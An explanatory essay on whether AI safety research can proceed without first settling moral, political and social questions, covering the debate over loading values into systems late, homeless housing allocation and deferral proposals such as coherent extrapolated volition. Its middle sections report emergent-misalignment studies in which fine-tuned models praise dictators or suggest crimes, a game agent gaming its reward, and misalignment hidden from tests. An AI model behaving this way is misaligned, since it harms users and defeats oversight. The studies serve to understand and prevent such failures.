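# How AI risk research should relate to social, political and moral theory

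## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, sorts risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from wide deployment, such as job losses. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Technical safety research is the part of the field that studies and changes the systems themselves, through training, testing and analysis. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims people intend it to have.

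All of these risks involve people as well as machines. A company that releases an unsafe model has competitors and shareholders, and calling a harm serious involves a judgement about what matters. Some researchers think work on AI risk must therefore start from an understanding of institutions, politics and human values. Others think it can proceed alongside studying these subjects, or before. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because people can use "needs" to make several different claims.

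It helps to know where human judgement enters an AI system. Developers first train a language model, a program that produces text, on an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. At this stage the model can continue a sentence but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with scraps of legislation and calendar facts.

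Later stages of training turn this into something useful. Several use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes to get more reward. The reward is easy to define for a board game, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful or decent answer, so developers ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences among its answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert notes that this method is now one component among several; another rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

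The reward is at best a proxy for the real objective, and hard optimisation tends to find cases where the two differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Getting the reward to track the objective is a technical problem, but somebody also has to choose the objective and, when a system is trained on human feedback, whose preferences count. Gabriel, a philosopher who wrote the paper at the AI company DeepMind, therefore divides alignment into a technical part (how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode).

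### What each body of theory would contribute

Social theorists study how institutions behave. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises conduct, such as a court, a market, a firm or a state. One claim about institutions is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion, cited in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), that AI's need for large datasets and computing power favours centralised government. Whether he is right matters a good deal for AI risk, and testing a model in a laboratory would not settle it.

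Political theory is about who may decide, and by what right. Gabriel raises this question about the choice of principles for AI. Since people hold competing conceptions of value, he asks how to prevent some of them from simply imposing theirs on the rest.

Moral theory is about what is good or right. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that philosophers generally use "value" for what ought to be promoted in the world, whereas a working definition from technological design is what is important to people in their lives. Researchers can use a survey to find out what is important to people, but not what ought to be promoted, because people could be mistaken about that. Gabriel concludes that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from the choices people already make.

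Whether a rule is sound is a moral question, and whether someone has the right to impose it is a political one. The two are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ, as when a legitimate council votes for a bad rule or someone imposes a sound rule without the right to do so.

### Needed for what?

Consider a modest piece of technical work. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied language models that compare cases two at a time, for instance which of two emergency patients to treat first. A model that puts A before B, B before C and C before A has produced a circle, and no ranking of the three fits its answers. The researchers count the circles and compute

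ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible for that many cases. A value of 1 means that the comparisons contain no such contradictions, and 0 means that they contain as many as they could.

Did this work need theory to *begin*? Hardly. Nobody has to settle what justice is in order to count circles. (A determined defender of theory could reply that the reason for counting them is partly moral: the researchers themselves appeal to consistent treatment as a standard of fair procedure. But that takes a familiar idea, and no finished theory.)

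Whether the work needs theory to be complete depends on its goal. The researchers already have a number, but they acknowledge that they do not yet have a ranking that people have reason to trust, because their measures cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. To go further, someone has to say what would count as bias.

Another matter is *knowing whether it helps*. A hospital could use a good consistency score to catch unreliable software, or cite the same score as a reason to drop the nurse's review. Finding out which is more likely requires knowledge of hospitals, which a better formula will not provide.

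An argument can support one of these claims without supporting the others. If values must enter an AI system at some point, its builders need moral theory, or something that serves the same purpose, before they can finish the system, but not necessarily before they start. A researcher with the right values and an excellent method could still be wrong about what will happen once a company or an army gets hold of it.

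### Four relations between the inquiries

*Theory first* is the view that social, political or moral theory must reach results before technical safety research can properly begin. Only this view depends on the claim about when safety research can begin, and it could delay that research indefinitely if scholars have never agreed on the theory in question.

*Parallel work* is the view that both inquiries can run at the same time and that people can combine the results at the end. Someone who holds this view can accept that the technical work can't be completed without theory, but must assume that nothing either group finds along the way changes the other group's task.

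*Deferral* is the view that people should leave moral and political questions to a later process, possibly with AI's help. Gabriel uses "the simple thesis" for the belief that engineers can solve the technical part first and load any values afterwards, and he observes that this belief sometimes tacitly implies that philosophy can wait. On the parallel view, moral philosophers should be working on these questions now, whereas on the deferring view the present job is to keep the questions open and make sure that somebody will still be able to answer them.

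*Integration* is the view that AI risk research and social, political and moral theory must inform each other throughout, because neither can reach its goal alone. Gabriel leans toward this view about moral theory, arguing that the methods engineers use to build a system may influence which values they can encode.

A person can consistently hold different views about moral, social and political theory. She might defer moral theory because she expects later generations to know more, and still insist on integration with social theory because competition between companies affects which safety methods anyone adopts. She might also think political theory comes first wherever a system will exercise public power, since no one should build one before it is clear who may instruct it. Three senses of "needs" and three kinds of theory give at least nine claims, and there is no obvious reason to accept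 or reject them all together.

### An example: whom to house first

Suppose a city wants an AI system to advise it on which homeless household should get the next vacant home. In the United States of the 1980s and 1990s, housing help was given out first come, first served or by what amounted to a lottery, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). Since 2012, the federal housing department has required the communities it funds to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first (USC Center for AI in Society, 2023). Los Angeles already does this with a 35-question survey that produces a score from 0 to 17.

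Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who shape the policy for matching homeless people with services in Los Angeles. By their count, Los Angeles has more than 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them occupied. The researchers showed the interviewees a method by Tang and colleagues that uses past records to estimate how each person would fare with each kind of help, and assigns people to queues so that as many as possible leave homelessness.

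Some of the open questions are technical. One is whether the records are good enough to learn from. Interviewees called them "messy" and "really crappy", and one doubted that anybody tracks whether a placement worked out. Another is whether the system would give the same answer twice. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) had two language models each rank households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice. The correlation between a model's two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. These models were small and far weaker than current ones, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a city would get today, but a city would still have to run the test.

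The first moral question is whether to prioritize the people in the worst position or those whom a home would help most. Homeless services prioritize those in the worst position, while medical triage often prioritizes those who would benefit most. The second question is what fairness between groups means. It could mean that racial groups receive housing at equal rates or that they leave homelessness at equal rates. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one policy is very unlikely to achieve both. In Los Angeles, a committee of the city and county's homelessness agency found that Black clients received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, but returned to homelessness at much higher rates. The interviewees disagreed about which measure to prefer. One distrusted equal outcomes because the model would learn from a history of unequal treatment.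 Another objected to equal rates of supportive housing because not everyone needs it.

Who may set the rule and who may override it are political questions, and at present they have no single answer. Washington sets the general priority, funders attach conditions to particular buildings, and undocumented people cannot get permanent supportive housing. One interviewee said that when a politician calls about a particular client, the staff have to act regardless of the client's score.

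The social questions concern what people will do once the system is in use. Applicants and their case managers may know that a high score leads to housing, and several interviewees suspected that answers were inflated. One expected busy, stressed staff to start treating suggestions as rules. Staff incentives matter too. Pokharel and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that policies often put the most vulnerable first, while workers are judged on outcomes that favour whoever would benefit most.

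A single finding can raise questions of every kind. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that in 2021 the survey placed 39% of white adults in the most vulnerable group, against 33% of Black and 35% of Latino adults. The survey's questions may measure need badly, or some people may be less willing than others to tell a stranger about drug use or prison. How large a gap would be unjust depends on what the city owes to whom. The agency also had to decide what to do in the meantime. It planned to drop the survey but kept using it because it had no replacement.

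Of the four relations, parallel work gets some support from this case. Tang and colleagues' method produced two policies, one with equal housing rates across racial groups and one with equal rates of leaving homelessness. They estimate that each would have got about 300 more people out of homelessness than the historical policy did. The engineers could build the method without choosing between the two ideals. But a council that chose equal rates of leaving homelessness might be setting a goal that the city can't check, because the city tracks outcomes poorly. The council would learn this only from the people who handle the data, which favours integration.

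Pokharel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kube and colleagues in which 458 online participants chose between pairs of homeless households. Seeing predictions of who would become homeless again nudged undecided participants towards the households with better prospects. An apparent question of interface design, whether to display a prediction, therefore affected a moral choice. However, the participants were lay people making simulated decisions, and experienced caseworkers may be harder to influence.

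### Wiener's warning

The worry about aims is much older than these systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. When he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in. He warned that anyone who uses one needs to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", rather than something that only resembles it.

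One of his examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive.

The factory owner knows roughly what he wants and has the right to decide it; he has only failed to put it into the program. A country's citizens disagree about what they want, so someone must have the authority to speak for them, and the same is true of the city with too few homes. Wiener did not pursue this difference. He also warned that, because machines are fast, human criticism of them may come long after it could do any good. This is a reason against deferring the choice of purpose once a machine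 is running, but a much weaker reason against deferring it while the machine is still switched off.

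## Can technical work proceed without deciding on values?

Leaving a machine's purpose open makes sense only if engineers can build the machine without knowing its purpose. Some researchers believe they mostly can. Their argument has three premises: that one can define an aligned system without saying which aims are good, that a method for giving a system one aim would also work for another, and that people can choose the aims late without spoiling the engineers' work.

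### A definition that leaves the aims out

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose she asks for a birthday cake, and the system orders one with nuts because it does not know about a guest's allergy. On Christiano's definition the system is aligned but badly informed. If it orders the right cake so that she will trust it with her bank account, which it plans to empty, it is misaligned, even though she got the cake she wanted. A researcher can reach both verdicts without deciding whether what the operator wants is good.

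*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two approaches. In the one that looks older, engineers define an objective that captures what people want and have the system optimise it, so somebody has to settle the objective at the start. In Christiano's, they build a system that intends to do what a person wants and then make it competent. The person doesn't have to spell out her aims and can change them when she likes. The system will still get things wrong, but by mistake rather than out of malice, which might rule out the most damaging behaviour.

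Christiano later described alignment as one part of the larger task of making AI go well, alongside making AI systems competent and coping with their impacts on the world. Someone who works on alignment in his sense can therefore agree that the choice of aims matters enormously, while classing it under a different part of the larger task.

The word "alignment" was meant to be neutral. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California had earlier used the term "Friendly AI", which made the whole problem sound like one of putting good values into a machine. They wanted a name that also covered the problem of getting a very capable system to pursue any chosen goal at all.

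However, the term "AI alignment" has so little content that people can easily apply it to different ideals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find at least three: that systems reliably do the tasks their developers set, that deployed systems do not create or worsen harmful trends in society, and that powerful future systems do not take over. Progress on one ideal can set back another. A model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but a researcher who fears a takeover may object, because a model that understands its situation better is also better able to scheme against its overseers. Choosing which property to call alignment therefore involves a judgement about which harms to worry about. Jha and colleagues note that only part of this judgement is moral. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and people who give it low priority mostly think it unlikely.

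The words "trying" and "wants" in Christiano's definition also need clarifying. On "trying", Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to express mathematically what it is for an AI system to intend something, and that asking the system helps only if one already trusts its answer. "Wants" could refer to the wants of one person, a company, a country or everybody, and it could mean their instructions, their intentions, or what they would prefer if they were better informed. An engineer who collects training data has to make these choices, at least provisionally, even if the definition leaves them open.

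Even so, the premise that alignment has a value-neutral definition holds up fairly well when there is a single operator whose wishes nobody disputes. Plenty of technical work remains in that case. A system can exploit loopholes in its objective or tamper with the channel through which people give it feedback. It can also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Everyone agreed that the boat in CoastRunners was supposed to finish the race, so its failure to finish did not come from a disagreement about ethics. Researchers can study that kind of failure before people agree about justice.

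### The simple thesis and Gabriel's objections

The simple thesis is that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment in a way that lets people load any values they like later on. This is a stronger claim than Christiano's definition because it covers any values and lets people choose them later. Gabriel argues against it, giving three reasons to think that the technical and normative parts of alignment are interrelated.

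The tools used in technical work may favour some moral theories over others. A reinforcement learning program is trained to maximise its total reward over time. Act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, has the same structure, so an engineer who accepts it can use happiness as the reward. Rights are harder to fit in, because a right is a claim that others may not override merely to increase the total.

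A small calculation brings out the difficulty. Suppose an engineer tries to build in respect for rights by penalising violations, so that the system maximises

U − λV

where U is the benefit it produces, V is the number of rights it violates and λ is the penalty for each. The system will then violate a right whenever it expects a benefit greater than λ, which means that the right has a price. The engineer can raise λ until no realistic benefit would be large enough. But if every available action carries some small chance of a violation, the system will end up caring about almost nothing except reducing that chance. She could instead forbid certain actions outright, but Gabriel notes that methods of this kind require her to specify the constraints completely in advance, and that systems tend to respect them only approximately.

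Theories on which people should have enough of certain goods raise a related problem, since a system that maximises a good doesn't stop once people have enough of it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responded with "quantilizers", designs that potentially make a system indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes instead of always pursuing the best. This example can support either side, because accommodating a different value required a different method, as Gabriel would expect, but the researchers did find one.

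One difficulty that Gabriel raised in 2020 has eased. He observed that Kantian theories, and theories that ground morality in principles people could justify to each other, require an agent to understand what a reason is, which most systems of the time did not. A developer can now give a language model a rule about rights in ordinary words, and the model can discuss the reasons for it at length. But the model might still break the rule when doing so would do a great deal of good, and the penalty calculation is a reason to check whether it does.

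Gabriel's other two reasons concern attempts to avoid choosing values by having machines learn them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers what reward would explain it. A robot arm can learn a task from a human expert in this way. For a machine to learn good conduct in the same way, engineers would have to say who the moral expert is. If the machine learns from large numbers of people instead, they have to decide whether to include the behaviour of sociopaths. If they let many artificial agents interact in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones, they need a standard for "most moral".

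Researchers also cannot avoid deciding on values by gathering more data, because even a large number of people can be mistaken about what they ought to do.

Both points seem right. They imply that somebody must eventually choose values, and that no data set will make the choice for them. But a believer in the simple thesis can accept this and still hold that the choice can wait. Only the argument about moral structure bears on whether it can.

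Kenton and colleagues, who include Gabriel, add a version of that argument that does not depend on reinforcement learning. The data available depends on the target. Instructions are easy to record, but nobody has a record of what people would want if they were fully informed, and evidence about their long-term well-being arrives slowly and from unreliable sources. A team that built its whole method around recorded instructions might have to start again if its client later decided that the system should serve people's well-being. This objection does not prove that the simple thesis is impossible, but it still counts against it because the thesis is a practical claim.

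### Content indifference

Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, calls the assumption behind the simple thesis "content indifference". The post grew out of work at the AI Objectives Institute, which studies AI in the context of markets, bureaucracies and politics. Grietzer criticises a picture of alignment associated with the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s, in which advanced systems either have learned a human's values or have a motive to take over. On this picture, the essential task is to teach machines human values, and which values to teach is a separate question for governance. Grietzer accepts that this picture no longer dominates technical research but thinks it still shapes discussions of strategy.

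The objection is that different values may have different "type-signatures", a term from programming, where a function's type signature states what kind of input it takes and what kind of output it returns. In the housing case, "house as many people as possible" is a quantity that a program can count. "Treat applicants with respect" needs examples, and people to judge them. "Let the neighbourhoods have a say" concerns who speaks before the system makes a recommendation, so it does not describe any single recommendation. A training method that handles the first goal well might have no way to incorporate the last.

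Grietzer presents this only as a possibility, no less plausible than its opposite. Someone might still discover a fully general way to point a machine at values, for instance by reading them from a brain. Timing also matters, because early AI systems will affect what people believe and how they earn a living, and so the conditions under which others build later systems. People who postpone the choice of values may find that the systems they built in the meantime have influenced what they choose.

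Another of Grietzer's observations supports separating technical work from questions about values. People can be respectful and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about. If machines could do the same, engineers would not need a complete account of anybody's values to build something safe.

### Swapping one set of principles for another

These arguments depend on what training methods can do, so experiments should help. One group of experiments favours the simple thesis. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers write down principles and use them to produce training material for the model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to give three openly available models 11 different characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They report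 that this changed the models more effectively than giving them instructions at the start of a conversation or adjusting their internal signals directly.

The procedure stayed the same and only the content varied, as content indifference predicts. The method also worked for malevolence, which is uncomfortable but good evidence that it does not depend on the content being nice. But humor and care are matters of manner and general disposition. A model that has acquired a caring character may still be unable to follow a theory of rights when violating it offers a tempting benefit, or to apply one city's rule about whom to house first and then another's.

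Maiya and colleagues also describe the changes as holistic, meaning that the whole character changed. This suits a developer who wants a new character better than one who wants to change a single value and keep the rest.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tried to measure what else moves when someone pushes a model towards or away from one value. They used a list of 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, grouped into ten broad ones such as security, power and hedonism. Four language models judged actions in everyday social situations before and after the push. The researchers assembled 29,568 combinations of situation, value and action and set aside 9,002 of them for testing. On these they computed how far each broad value shifted in each case, and then how strongly the shifts in each pair of values went together. Their summary score is

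nVAT = ‖R‖ / √n

where R is the table of correlations between shifts, ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and n is the number of values. A low score means that the values moved almost independently. (Taken literally the formula could never give less than 1, since every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the published scores presumably leave those entries out.)

Chen and Shen conclude that values shift together in structured ways that partly follow the organisation of human values. Interventions with similar effects on the target value could also differ in how much they changed other values. Their results support a more cautious conclusion. When they used examples in the prompt to shift a value, coupling scores were between 0.09 and 0.15, which is weak. For one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain on the target value ranged from 0.02 to 0.55 while the score stayed between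 0.09 and 0.12. Larger gains on the target did not come with larger changes in other values, so it is unclear how much of the change in those values the intervention caused. The researchers retrained only one of the four models, a small one. The study's question is more useful than its answer, because a developer who checks only the target value would not notice changes in the others.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

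Betley and colleagues found much larger side effects in an experiment published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

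*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the safer guide because nobody could have chosen those 48 questions after seeing the answers.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that, in the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. So the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. A natural guess is that training on answers that seem ill-intentioned moves the model towards the sort of character who would give them.

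Researchers at OpenAI then found the same thing in other domains (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated good and bad answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance. Only the models fine-tuned on the bad answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

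Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, using an automatic grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a number for each answer, so it had no malicious text to copy, but it still became misaligned in many of the tests. They infer that a bad character is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already learned a representation of one in its original training. They also compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they call a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

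If that is how it works, developers can't replace a language model's values and leave everything else unchanged. Training a model to cut corners on one task may also change its broader character. A government office might fine-tune a model to be curt with applicants and find that the model's medical advice had changed too. Nobody has run that experiment, and there may be no effect, but the office would have to test for it.

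There are good reasons not to make too much of this. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several openly available models and asked each one 822 questions. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from the average of the training examples. The closer a question was to the training examples, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The bad behavior spread widely but unevenly, and researchers could predict where it would appear.

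Li and colleagues then kept the content of the training examples and changed only the format, turning bad advice into computer code or flawed code into advice. The effect fell by 52.5% on average. They take these results as evidence against the idea that the whole model adopts an evil persona. An automatic judge scored how evil the answers were and agreed only moderately with human raters, which is some reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

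Nadaf, an independent researcher, found signs of a shared persona in a model with 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. When he blocked a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also lost the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. If this held generally, it would be harder to change one value at a time, although this is a single result on a single model. His tests also didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%. The control that supports the usual interpretation may therefore not hold for every model.

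The simple thesis depends a good deal on whether developers can undo the damage, because people can load values late into a model that is easy to correct. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Later work makes this result look less reassuring. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues showed that further training on harmless data can hide the problem from general tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the original training material.

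In both the experiments on written principles and those on bad advice, a modest amount of training changed a model's conduct across many subjects. It seems fairly easy to change a model's overall character, and harder to change one part without affecting the rest. The resulting character also depends on things that have no moral content, such as whether the training examples are advice or code. Even a committee that chose the principles with great care could not predict from the text alone how the trained model would behave.

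### Three axes in place of two parts

The discussion so far has assumed that alignment has a technical part and a normative part, and has asked how closely they are connected. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this division is unhelpful, because people can know that alignment has a normative part without knowing how to decide which values to use. LaCroix proposes treating alignment as a case of the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, as an employer does to an employee.

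On this view, things can go wrong along three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns whether the system's formal goal captures the real one. The *information* axis concerns whether people can observe and check what the system does. The *principals* axis concerns whose goals count, and whether those people agree. LaCroix calls the axes orthogonal because success on one does not guarantee success on another. For example, a system with a perfect objective can still fail people who cannot check its work, and a transparent system with an accurate objective can benefit its owner but harm everyone else.

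His example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers cannot observe future crime, so they use records of past arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crimes took place. The software sends more police to the same areas, where they make more arrests, and those arrests become the next round of data. The residents, the people most affected, have the least opportunity to correct the records. An engineer trying to fix only the formula would soon have to deal with the police department and the neighbourhood too.

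LaCroix suggests that progress on one axis can cause trouble on another. Including more people among the principals makes the objective harder to define, and a more refined objective may need methods that are harder to inspect. If such trade-offs are common, the technical work and the work on values cannot be done separately and joined at the end, because the results of each will change what the other needs to achieve.

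LaCroix's argument is structural, though, and he does not measure how often the trade-offs occur. He concedes that they vary. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a narrow task with an easily stated goal, and few people had conflicting interests in it. On his account, alignment should become harder as systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. So separating the technical part from the normative part may work well enough for a protein model but badly for a general assistant that millions of people use.

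LaCroix's framework also leaves room for much separate technical work. Tools that reveal what a system is doing would reduce the gap on the information axis whoever the principals are. The fine-tuning experiments also cast doubt on his claim that human agents have values of their own, whereas an AI system's "values" are just the objective that people programmed. A model that researchers fine-tuned on insecure code praised dictators, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

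### What remains of the thesis

The strongest form of the simple thesis, that any values can be loaded into an AI system at any time, has little support. No one has shown that current methods can accommodate every moral view, and fine-tuning has side effects that designers did not choose. The claim that engineers can avoid choosing values altogether is even weaker, because Gabriel's questions about whose conduct to learn from have no technical answer.

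Much technical safety research can begin, and make progress, before anyone settles which values to use. This includes work on systems that exploit loopholes or conceal what they are doing, because those failures would undermine almost any aim. It also includes research on why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly, which whoever chooses the values will need. Gabriel distinguishes a minimal form of alignment, which ties a system to some plausible account of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximal form, which seeks the best values for society as a whole. Separating technical work from the choice of values is much easier to defend for the minimal form, since people who disagree about justice can still agree that a system should not deceive its operators or cause a catastrophe. But a system that is safe in this sense could still fall far short of what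 people want.

Gabriel suggests that the simple thesis may still identify a good design principle, namely that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values. He calls this "value-open design" and adds that the AI community may have to aim for it deliberately. Later experiments support this view. A developer who wants later users to be able to change one value would have to train the model on several alternatives and check each time what else had changed, using questions both close to the training material and far from it. She might find that her method instills some values accurately but distorts others, which is better to learn before the whole industry adopts it.

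Leaving values open also requires decisions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes to fix the form that values must take while leaving their content open. For example, designers could require every value to have a justification that connects it to human situations and practices, in order to keep out arbitrary goals and social pressures that only look like values. A city could then change its mind about whom to house first without rebuilding the system. But someone who thinks that an obligation comes from divine command, and needs no justification in human practice, might find that the system could not represent her view. The designers would have to decide whether to accommodate her, so they would face a question in moral philosophy while still choosing the format of their data.

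## Leaving moral questions to a later process

Even if designers cannot avoid moral philosophy altogether, they might still defer most of its questions. Proponents of deferral would leave them to a future generation, a wiser machine, or a procedure that works out what people would want if they had thought harder.

Those who would leave moral questions to a later process argue roughly that people today are probably wrong about some important ones, and that successors with more knowledge and more time to think will make fewer mistakes. In their view, most of these questions can wait, but nobody can recover from extinction or from permanently fixing the wrong values in place. They conclude that the urgent task is to survive and keep options open.

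### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most detailed proposal and one of the oldest. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his "volition", and proposes that the first very powerful AI system should work out humanity's volition and act on it.

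The system would model each person and estimate what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer or more cleverly. It would also take into account the kind of person she would like to be. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition does not include the murder. The system would also model people growing up together and arguing with one another, since people do not form their values in isolation. It would leave out desires that people would not want it to count.

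Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how much to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain that volition to the person as she is now.

Then the system looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many people's volitions and no strong disagreement to counter it. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm and clear wish of 10% of humanity might block a faint and muddled wish of 60%. The system also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our remote future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow, the system should not fill people's lives with it. But it would have good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that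 exist.

If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic, the system should shut down safely instead of guessing. If they cohere, its first task is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which could be a different AI, a constitution or nothing at all. (Yudkowsky revised the essay within two days of writing it. He decided that the rules about blocking and acting mostly belonged to this later stage, because a starting procedure that demands compromise is very hard to escape from.)

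This process is meant to keep programmers from writing their own morality into the system. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. He reasons that he should not build in his own commandments, because he would not advise the terrorists to build in theirs.

### Philosophy after the emergency

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the general strategy in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "indirect normativity", which means specifying a procedure for an AI system to find out what is valuable, instead of specifying the values. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, gives the example of referring the system to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal is one version. Another would be to tell a system to do what is morally right and let it discover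 what that is.

Bostrom also suggested that philosophers put some of the eternal questions aside for a while. If much better philosophers are on the way, human or artificial, then solving an old puzzle today mostly gets us the answer sooner, while work on reaching that point safely affects whether anyone will be there to receive it. This is sensible advice about free will. It is less clearly sensible about some other questions, which people need answered before those philosophers arrive.

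William MacAskill and Toby Ord, also philosophers, would leave the thinking to living people. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* recounts how Ord divides humanity's prospects into stages. The present stage began in 1945 and is one of constant danger, with a one in six chance of disaster this century. Once humanity is secure, Ord writes in a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, it will have "room to breathe" and can take its time deciding which future would be best. People would act on the answer only after this period, which he calls the Long Reflection.

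MacAskill imagines the reflection starting when the risk of extinction is "basically zero". According to *Long reflection*, another entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he has suggested it could last perhaps a million years, about three times as long as our species has existed.

In a long reflection, living people can object along the way, which is an advantage over having a machine predict what they would have said. But the long reflection does not remove the problem of building an AI with suitable aims. A society might need very capable AI to bring the risk of extinction close to zero, and its builders would have to give it some aims before the reflection started. Those aims would need to be definite enough to protect people but loose enough to leave later decisions to them.

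### Would later people do better?

People are almost certainly wrong about some moral questions now. Yudkowsky points out how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's normal practices will look like that later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. People also disagree about abortion, animals and what the rich owe the poor, so if anybody is right, many others are wrong. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths could still accept that people hold views they would come to regret.

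The claim that successors will do better needs more support. New knowledge settles some disputes, such as those that depend on whether fish feel pain. A less clear case is Yudkowsky's example of an American of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He uses the example to question whether the past should have a veto over the future, which seems fair. But people in 2000 approved of the changes partly because the changes had shaped them. A society that had drifted into cruelty would also find its ancestors squeamish.

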